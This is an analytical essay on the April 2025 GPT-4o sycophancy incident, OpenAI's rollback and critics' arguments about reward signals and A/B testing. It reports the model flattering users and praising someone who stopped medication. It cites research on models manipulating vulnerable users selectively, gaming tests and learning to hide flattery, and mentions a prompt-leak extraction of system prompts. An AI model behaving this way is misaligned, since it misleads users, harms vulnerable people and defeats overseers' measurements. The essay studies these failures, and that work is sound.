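# Zvi Mowshowitz on the GPT-4o sycophancy incident and OpenAI's rollback

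## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and endorsed nearly anything they told it. This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reported that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but the methods that produced the flattery are of interest beyond that model.

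Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional *Magic: The Gathering* player, publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which collects AI news and comments on it, often by quoting other people's posts and replying to them. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, credited him with "some of the most comprehensive coverage". Mowshowitz wrote three posts about the update: *GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant* on 28 April, *GPT-4o Responds to Negative Feedback* on 30 April and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* on 5 May. His central charge was that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement", meaning that it trained or selected the model, on purpose or in effect, for how much users like it and return to it. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported it to a general readership. Whether the charge is fair depends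 largely on how OpenAI develops new versions of a model and decides to release them.

### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

OpenAI put the first GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates under the same name, all concerned with personality and helpfulness. It described the update procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, after the rollback.

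Each update starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to continue text it is given. A base model can write but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model to imitate ideal responses to prompts, written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

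The scores are the reward signals, and there are several of them. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's published rules and whether users like it. The signals carry different weights, and the mix of signals and weights shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's post does not give the formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

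R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is one signal's score for an answer and each w is that signal's weight. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer gets the higher total, 0.80 to 0.58. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.60, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though both signals still measure the same things.

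OpenAI later disclosed that the April update had used thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers in ChatGPT, as an additional reward signal. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they only record how someone felt on reading an answer, not whether the advice worked out a month later.

An update also bundles many small changes. OpenAI's teams test the changes separately, combine the promising ones into a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. The evaluation in use in April 2025 had several parts:

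- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In what the company informally calls vibe checks, internal experts spend time talking to the model and judge how it feels to use.
- Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user could do, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress over time.
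- In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new model and OpenAI compares their behaviour with that of the rest: their thumbs, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

User approval can therefore count twice, first as a reward in training and again in the A/B test that helps decide whether the model ships. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in that test.

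The experts judge a model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI first issued it in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes its statement that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them". Under the Spec, a user who asks for criticism of their work should get a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The April model was therefore defective by OpenAI's own standard.

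Retraining a model is slow, but OpenAI can make quick changes by editing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before the user's message in the model's input. Editing the prompt doesn't change the trained network, so a new version can go out overnight.

### From the rollout to Altman's admission

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025). OpenAI published no detailed changelog, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) lists the changes the company did disclose: changes to when and how the model saved memories of its users, better performance in science and mathematics, and more active steering of conversations towards "productive results".

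The first complaint came less than ten minutes after Altman's announcement, when a user told him that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately" (Jay Peters, *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, The Verge). Altman soon replied "yeah it glazes too much", using slang for heaping praise on someone, and "will fix". PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces the reply with its date, 25 April.

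That date doesn't quite fit OpenAI's own chronology. The company wrote that it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early use and that the problem was clear by Sunday, but its chief executive had publicly conceded the main point on Friday. He may have thought it was a minor flaw of style, and the word "glazes" makes it sound like one.

The flattery began before the April update. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 27 March, promising better intuition and creativity and fewer emojis. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained at the time that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. Users had already found the March version excessively flattering, according to Vox's *When an AI tells you you’re perfect* (2025), and the April one made it much worse. In a fuller statement on Sunday 27 April, which VentureBeat (2025) printed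 in full, Altman wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though with some very good parts. He said fixes would come "asap", some that day and some during the week.

### The answers that users reported

By then X and Reddit were full of examples. The best known came from a Reddit user who asked GPT-4o about a business selling literal "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reprinted much of the reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and praised the proposed product names one by one. According to the Reddit post's title, GPT-4o also advised investing $30,000. The example is better documented than most because the user published the prompt along with the answer.

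Josh Whiton, an X user, sent GPT-4o a message full of misspellings and bad grammar, asking it to estimate his IQ. VentureBeat quotes the reply, which placed him "easily in the 130–145 range", above about 98 to 99.7 per cent of people, and described comparing him with most people as almost an insult. The message contained no evidence for such a high estimate, and its errors were slight evidence against it, so the praise cannot have been based on anything he had written.

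In perhaps the most alarming of the widely shared screenshots, a user announced that they had stopped taking their medication and had left their family, who they said were making radio signals come through the walls. GPT-4o thanked them for their trust and wrote, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The user's message reads like a description of psychosis, but @AISafetyMemes, the campaigning account that posted it, presented it as an example prompt. Gaby Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge had entered the same text and received a more measured reply. This was the only attempt to reproduce the answer that the press reported, and its failure does not show that the screenshot was fake. ChatGPT's answers vary from one try to the next, a user's saved memories and custom instructions can alter them,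 and OpenAI was changing the system prompt during those days.

A second medication story is easy to confuse with the first. A Reddit user said they told ChatGPT they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a "spiritual awakening journey", and that it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." CNN (2025) reported the exchange based on the user's account. Tom Gerken covered the case for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

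The remaining examples also rest on screenshots. One user claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. GPT-4o responded that the choice was not wrong, but "just revealing", according to CNN. Another user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o responded that this was "incredibly powerful". VentureBeat reported that a third user posted a long exchange that, in the user's view, ended with GPT-4o openly endorsing terrorism.

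The screenshots are a poor sample and can't show how often the model gave such answers. People post the most absurd answer they get, some of them fish for it, and a screenshot leaves out the memories and instructions behind a conversation. But the case for a real change in the model does not depend on any single screenshot, because OpenAI conceded the pattern in its own description of the update. It wrote that the model had aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

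### The system-prompt patch

OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt, released late on the night of Sunday 27 April. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, announced it on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote", suggesting that the old prompt had caused the problem.

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, so Willison asked whether anyone had captured the text before and after the change. A well-known jailbreaker, @elder_plinius, had extracted both versions with a prompt-leak attack, which induces a model to reveal its hidden instructions. Willison (2025) described the difference on 29 April in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation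 and to "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI asked it to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The instruction to match the user's mood looked like the whole explanation. A model following it would presumably give enthusiastic responses to an elated user and indignant ones to an angry user, and McLaughlin's post strengthened the inference. On 30 April Willison wrote that, in the absence of a denial, he had decided to believe that removing the line was part of the fix.

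Willison later corrected himself in an update to his comparison, reporting that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause and that other observers had found it in much earlier versions of the prompt. Since the line was already there when the model behaved tolerably, it cannot by itself explain the sudden change. The new wording was a stopgap, meant to limit the flattery while OpenAI replaced the underlying model.

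Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, had offered a reason why a prompt would not be enough. As The Decoder summarised his view, once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), and nobody can simply switch it off from outside. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is consistent with that, since the Sunday patch would have solved the problem if the prompt had been at fault.

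### The rollback

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update altogether. This took about 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and said he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that everyone was on an older GPT-4o by late Tuesday. OpenAI called it "an earlier version" and gave no version number.

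After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said there might be a metaphorical sense to explore, but no evidence that any human is an actual deity. Her question was milder than the declaration in the screenshot, so comparing the two answers doesn't reliably show what the rollback changed.

OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday, 29 April, and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Mowshowitz's first post had come out the day before, as the company was starting the rollback.

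## Mowshowitz's first two posts and the charge of optimizing for engagement

When Mowshowitz published *GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant*, OpenAI had offered only short posts on X and a new system prompt. *GPT-4o Responds to Negative Feedback* followed on Wednesday 30 April, the day after the company's first explanation. Semafor summarized his argument on 6 May without naming the post it drew on. According to its summary, he argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and that this was leading to "increasingly misaligned models", models that pursue something other than what their makers and users want. Semafor paraphrased him as saying that an AI that tries to fool people may not seem too bad now, but "we will not stay so fortunate in the future", when the models are smarter.

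### From pleasing answers to misaligned models

Mowshowitz gave more of the reasoning in his weekly roundup of 1 May 2025, *AI #114*, and in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People reward an answer that pleases them when they read it, whether or not it serves them later.
2. If a company trains a model on those rewards, or uses them to choose which version to release, it gets a model that pleases.
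3. A model that merely pleases is not what people want on reflection, nor what the company's own rules ask for, so it is misaligned.
4. People noticed the April model because its flattery was crude. They would find a more capable model's flattery harder to notice.

The conclusion is that a company that goes on working this way will produce models that are more misaligned and harder to catch.

It is hard to dispute that people on average prefer flattering answers, though plenty hate flattery, presumably including those who posted screenshots on X. Even a small average preference is enough to make a model sycophantic, because training applies it repeatedly. Herbie Bradley, whose post on the incident Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #114*, thought that any process aimed at the average person's preferences would tend towards sycophancy, since "our brains were not evolved to withstand such pressure".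 OpenAI later accepted a milder version of this claim, writing that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz wrote that A/B tests and thumbs data would drive sycophancy "up to an absurd level", and would fail similarly wherever "the median and mean outcomes are optimized at very different points". He gave no example, but suppose 99 users in 100 describe a harmless plan and gain one unit of benefit from hearing it praised, while the hundredth has stopped taking medication and loses 500 units from the same encouragement. The median user is better off by one unit, but the average falls by about four. Praise still gets better ratings, because a thumbs-down counts the same however much harm lies behind it, and the hundredth user may well have pressed thumbs-up anyway.

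Training on ratings also strengthens any behavior that happens to go along with high ratings. Mowshowitz reprinted a user's story that a GPT model had stopped speaking Croatian because Croatians were more likely to vote answers down. The story came without evidence, but the mechanism is ordinary, since a model can learn to avoid a language as readily as the fault that annoyed its speakers. In *AI #114*, he worried that companies training models this way are "creating drives and goals no one intended".

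Mowshowitz based his forecast about smarter models on faults he saw in several models. In the same week, he complained that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made things up and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, when writing code, would do "whatever it takes to make the tests technically pass". He expected such faults to get worse as models became more capable and companies did more reinforcement learning. He wrote that the dangers people had warned about were showing up early, in "relatively harmless and remarkably easy to spot form".

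This is the least secure part of the argument. Three faulty models in one spring suggest that such faults are common, but showing a trend towards subtler ones would take evidence over time, and subtle faults produce few screenshots. A model can also flatter without trying to fool anyone, since it may simply have learned which answers score well. Bradley made the more modest claim that models had long been sycophantic "more subtly" and that most people prefer them that way "as long as it is not too obvious". If he is right, OpenAI pushed an existing fault past the level users had been putting up with in April, which fits the complaints about the March version.

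### OpenAI's explanation of 29 April

OpenAI said the update adjusted GPT-4o's default personality to make it "feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of ...". The company said it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other user signals to teach its models to apply the Model Spec. This time, it said, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI added that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects, and that a single default personality can't suit every user.

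OpenAI's main promise was to revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The company also said it would steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in the system prompt, build more guardrails for honesty, let more users test a model before launch, and widen its evaluations to find other faults. Users would be able to choose from several default personalities and give feedback that changed their conversations in real time. OpenAI was also exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the defaults.

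On 5 May, Mowshowitz called this explanation "paper thin". He thought it contained little that people did not already know and seemed to suggest that OpenAI had learned little from the incident. Willison had called the post "relatively thin" on 30 April, though he thought it more notable that OpenAI had put anything about the bug on its news site at all. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, added on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in its use of user feedback.

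The verdict is fair on detail. OpenAI identified no particular change in the training, gave no weights and did not explain how the model had passed its tests. But the post supported Mowshowitz's case in one respect, since OpenAI itself traced the flattery to feedback that recorded what users liked at the time.

OpenAI's proposed fix is harder to judge because the company did not define long-term satisfaction. Asking people a month later whether the advice turned out well would correct the fault OpenAI described, but counting how many still use ChatGPT would bring it closer to the optimization for engagement that Mowshowitz objected to. Letting users choose among personalities raises a similar problem, because a user who picks the most flattering one is also giving OpenAI short-term feedback.

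Bradley and Mowshowitz also differed on whether a model that knows its user better would flatter less. Bradley hoped that personal agents with lasting memory would serve people's considered wishes. Mowshowitz expected memory to make sycophancy more effective, "if only because the AI now knows which answers would express sycophancy". Both could be right, depending on which uses of memory the company rewards the model for.

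### Approval, time and return visits

Engagement usually means something narrower than approval. On a social network, it means how long people stay and how often they come back, and neither follows from a thumbs-up. A user may rate a correct one-line answer highly and leave, or spend an hour arguing with a wrong answer and dislike every reply. So even if OpenAI trained its model on what users liked, that alone doesn't show it was optimizing for engagement in this sense. In its explanation of 29 April, the company wrote about feedback and satisfaction but didn't mention time spent or return visits.

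The way ChatGPT makes money further complicates the charge of optimizing for engagement. A site funded by advertising earns more from every extra minute, but a subscriber who pays OpenAI a flat monthly fee uses more computing with every extra answer. OpenAI needs that subscriber to renew, so it is more likely to target return visits than hours of use.

Flattery might bring users back indirectly. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, posted the day before OpenAI's explanation, Sean Goedecke imagined a user whom ChatGPT has persuaded that he is a genius. The user publishes a "groundbreaking" blog post that people ignore, or leaves a partner who seems to understand him less well than the chatbot does. He then goes back to the chatbot for comfort and sinks deeper into the illusion. Goedecke compared this to evangelists who, he said, send new converts door to door to meet rudeness so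 that they will come back to the warmth of the church. He also pointed to Character.AI, a site where people create chatbots for role-play and whose heaviest users, by his account, spend more than ten hours a day on it.

This account is plausible for people who use ChatGPT as a confidant, but it applies much less to someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Goedecke had no figures on how often it happens.

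### Releases chosen by A/B test

Daniel Paleka gave an answer that does not depend on the psychology of flattery in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*. He started from a sentence in OpenAI's second explanation that he thought people had neglected, where the company reported that the A/B testers seemed to like the April model.

Paleka argued that any change to a language model can have unintended effects on its behaviour, since even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model processes every message. Software companies guard against such effects with A/B tests, and release a new version to everyone only if the metrics go up. He thought the main metrics were likely to be retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. If the company releases only the versions that retain users,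 the changes that survive will favour retention, even if nobody set out to build a model that does so. Paleka also likened the procedure to a simple kind of reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, in which the trainer updates the model after a success and leaves it unchanged after a failure.

A toy calculation shows how this works. Suppose each candidate update changes the model's helpfulness by h and its flattery by f, where h and f are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let the effect on retention be

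Δ = ah + bf

If the company releases an update only when Δ is positive, the average change in flattery among the released updates is

E[f | Δ > 0] = b/√(a² + b²) × √(2/π)

This is above zero whenever flattery helps retention at all (b > 0). If helpfulness matters twice as much as flattery (a = 2, b = 1), each released update adds on average about 0.71 to helpfulness and 0.36 to flattery. The testers get a model that is both more helpful and more flattering, and the company can't tell from the retention figures alone how much each change contributed.

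Paleka did not think A/B testing had shaped models much so far. An A/B test yields one bit of information per update, release or don't, while reinforcement learning scores a great many answers. He counted five announced updates affecting his use of ChatGPT in October 2025, and at that rate a company makes only 60 such decisions a year. Selection by A/B test is therefore a poor explanation for a sudden jump in flattery, though it explains well why OpenAI would release a flattering model. Paleka expected the influence of A/B testing to grow. OpenAI had bought Statsig, which makes an A/B testing platform, in September 2025 and made Statsig's founder its chief technology officer for applications.

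The bigger gap in his argument is that he mostly inferred which metrics OpenAI used. His one concrete example was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He reported that the company tracks Codex's hourly user retention when it looks for regressions. OpenAI had not explained which patterns of use count in ChatGPT's A/B tests, or how much they count.

Paleka wanted researchers to measure the behaviour directly, by testing whether a model does any of these things:

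- agrees with users and leaves their misconceptions uncorrected
- suggests follow-up questions after it has already given an adequate answer
- avoids admitting "I don't know", so that the user won't try another model
- tolerates or encourages a one-sided emotional attachment to itself
- recommends a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature for free

Paleka suspected that these habits might bring less obvious ones. A model that avoids recommending alternatives might also choose its own maker's models when a user asks it to build an app, and one that prolongs sessions might teach less in each so that the learner returns more often. He drew on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour brings out others. DarkBench, an existing test for manipulative design in language models, includes a score for user retention, but he did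 not consider it a good substitute.

His list helps distinguish a model optimized for approval from one optimized for engagement. A model trained only on ratings would probably agree too readily, but there is no obvious reason for it to steer people towards a paid plan or teach only a little at a time. If those behaviors appeared together in successive versions of ChatGPT, they would be much better evidence for Mowshowitz's charge than flattery is.

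### Sycophancy as a dark pattern

Goedecke's title refers to a "dark pattern," a term from interface design for a feature that tricks people into doing what they would rather not do. His examples are subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, and prices that gradually rise during a purchase. He also applied the term to constant praise that leads people to spend more time with a chatbot.

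Goedecke gave several reasons why companies would build such a thing. One was reinforcement learning on people's ratings, though he later added a note that OpenAI said it had not previously used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for this. Another was competition on arena benchmarks, public rankings based on people's choices between two anonymous models' answers. He thought companies were targeting these deliberately. He also quoted Parakhin, whose team had planned, in the early days of chatbot memory, to show people the profiles the system kept of them. The team found that people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and hid the profiles. Parakhin said this sensitivity was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy" training. Since he had been at Microsoft, his account is better evidence that companies are tempted to train models this way than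 of what OpenAI did in April.

The nature of the backlash worried Goedecke. He thought people were objecting because the new GPT-4o was bad at flattery, at least with "jaded AI-familiar engineers", and that the average user might love it. The favourable A/B test fits his guess, but those users may have liked the model for its other improvements. His claim is also hard to refute as it stands, because he could attribute an outcry to clumsy flattery and silence to successful flattery. A fairer test would be to give people a mildly flattering model, tell them it was flattering them, and see whether they still wanted it.

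Some readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional, whereas sycophancy merely emerges from training. Goedecke gave a reasonable reply, close to Paleka's view, that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps the customer whether or not anyone broke it on purpose. He added that sycophancy is in any case "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention". He could point to incentives but had no direct evidence of intent at OpenAI. The company also withdrew the model within days, although its testers had apparently liked it. That seems to count against his claim, but concern for its reputation would also explain the withdrawal.

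In *The dangers of sycophancy*, the newsletter Transformer recommended Mowshowitz's discussion but emphasized product testing, calling the launch "an extremely irresponsible rollout" for a service of ChatGPT's size. Poor testing can explain how the model reached the public, but not why it flattered people. If testing was the main fault, a good test for sycophancy should prevent a repeat. But if Mowshowitz and Goedecke are right about the incentives, the test would remove only the flattery it can detect, and OpenAI would still have the same reasons to produce flattery that the test misses.

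## OpenAI's second explanation and Mowshowitz's reply

On 2 May, three days after its first explanation, OpenAI published a much longer one that also described how it trains and tests updates. Willison was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Mowshowitz replied on 5 May in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He thanked the company for the disclosure, which he called "far better than nothing", but thought OpenAI had not drawn general enough lessons from the failure.

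### How several changes combined

The April update combined candidate improvements to the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

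OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures or how much weight it lost. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

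flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins once w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With w at 40 per cent, the candid answer still wins narrowly, by 0.68 to 0.66. If another change makes the primary signal a little more lenient, so that the flattering answer scores 0.6 on it, the candid answer still wins without thumbs data, by 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, but a company that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

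The weights may also understate the influence of the thumbs data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thought OpenAI had probably used it to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts whether a user will press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argued that this reward model was too easy to over-optimize against, because reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, but if a model can learn to please people more easily than to be right, the thumbs signal will shape it more than its weight suggests.

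Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For light training, their result comes down to this approximation:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement rises if agreeing gets a higher average reward than correcting the user. It rises fastest when the model agrees half the time, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, compared with about 0.02 when it agrees 2 per cent of the time.

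Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. The study did not measure ChatGPT, but it supports OpenAI's account of how a reward can produce flattery. It also shows that training on preferences can reduce sycophancy where the reward favours correction.

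Thumbs data may be a particularly bad source of rewards, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes a model more sycophantic, since users whose questions reflect a misconception they hold will favour answers that repeat it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested something similar in a remark that Lambert quoted, and called the question "important and understudied".

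Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the models they tested were sycophantic even before reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the tendency. That doesn't explain a sudden jump in sycophancy between two versions of GPT-4o, but the April update also included fresher data, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's two posts also seem inconsistent. On 29 April, it described training with thumbs data as routine, but three days later it presented the thumbs reward as new in the April update. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years, and Mowshowitz took it to be the first. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose examples for the model to imitate, and first made them a direct reward in April. If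 thumbs data had shaped earlier models without much trouble, the fault lay in its new role or weight, and a complete ban on using it would be harder to justify.

### Why ratings miss rare harms

Mowshowitz would object to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at almost any weight. The gap he saw between median and mean outcomes can mislead a company even if every user rates honestly.

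Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flattery leaves a user one unit better off in nine chats out of ten and 20 units worse off in the tenth. Candour leaves the user one unit better off in seven chats and one unit worse off in three. Users press thumbs-up when a chat leaves them better off and thumbs-down otherwise, so flattery earns 90 per cent thumbs-up and candour 70 per cent. The median chat leaves users one unit better off in both cases, but on average flattery leaves them 1.1 units worse off per chat and candour 0.4 units better off. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would only show with more certainty that flattery is more popular.

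The example favours thumbs data, since it assumes that people know at once when an answer has harmed them. It also assumes that a model flatters either everyone or no one, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that a model can learn to flatter only some users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might to a therapist. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

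Another language model played the users. The researchers gave the vulnerable ones background stories that suggested they were gullible, but the result held without such direct hints. The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on feedback from the sensible majority to outweigh feedback from a vulnerable minority, because a model that can tell the groups apart gets the most reward by treating them differently. It can't show how often real users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues published the study about five months before the April update.

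### The decision to launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April model generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. In the vibe checks, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those comments but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

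Mowshowitz thought the process was "close to a five alarm fire", and wrote that OpenAI had "ignored their internal experts who noticed and raised the alarm". The second claim goes further than OpenAI's account, in which the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about a symptom of it, changes in tone and style. His criticism of the rules was better supported. OpenAI had no formal procedure for stopping a launch because of the model's personality, so even a tester who had identified the problem could only have offered an opinion for others to weigh.

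Lambert was more forgiving. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked strong in this case. He also noted that models often feel odd. Many programmers, for example, still thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than its predecessor. Researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings, and Lambert found it "impressive that things like this don't happen more often". OpenAI did not report how often its testers had voiced similar doubts about models that turned out fine, which would help show whether the launch was reckless or unlucky.

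### What Mowshowitz asked for

OpenAI promised several changes to its process, and some of them come close to what Mowshowitz wanted.

| | Mowshowitz's demand | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | A veto. If the testers collectively think a model is off, the company must convince them before it can launch. | Explicit approval of each model's behaviour, and blocked launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. |
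| Tests | A test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might fail, and a search for other likely faults. | A sycophancy test before release, and better evaluation of how well models follow the Spec. |
| Thumbs data | No binary user feedback as a reward, only as a way of assessing a model. | No commitment to stop. |

Mowshowitz contradicts himself on the launch decision. He first complains that he sees no "specific commitment not to make this wrong call again", but a little further on he quotes OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative signals and accepts it as "at least a form of" the veto he wanted. Under OpenAI's promise, however, the company's managers can still overrule the testers, whereas he would put the burden on whoever wants to launch. At a minimum, he wrote, OpenAI should find out why the testers think something is off before it goes ahead. That rule seems easy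 to follow, since it would usually delay a launch by only a few days, and asking the testers about the model's tone might have led OpenAI to discover the flattery.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company, also hoped OpenAI would build tests for every goal in the Model Spec, and he praised it for admitting that it had no sycophancy test. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he asked what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The experiment with simulated users by Williams and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would have revealed the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy benchmarks, because the benchmark questions did not resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

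A test can also lose its value once a company trains a model to pass it. Adler told Fortune that trying to remove sycophancy might teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI took this risk with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It then reported that sycophancy in early live traffic had fallen by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones, compared with the latest GPT-4o. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), called this a large improvement in the short term. But he feared that penalizing obvious flattery while still rewarding effective flattery would teach a model to hide it, as people learn to do. If OpenAI measured the fall with the same kind of score it used in training, it could have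 missed hidden flattery in both training and measurement.

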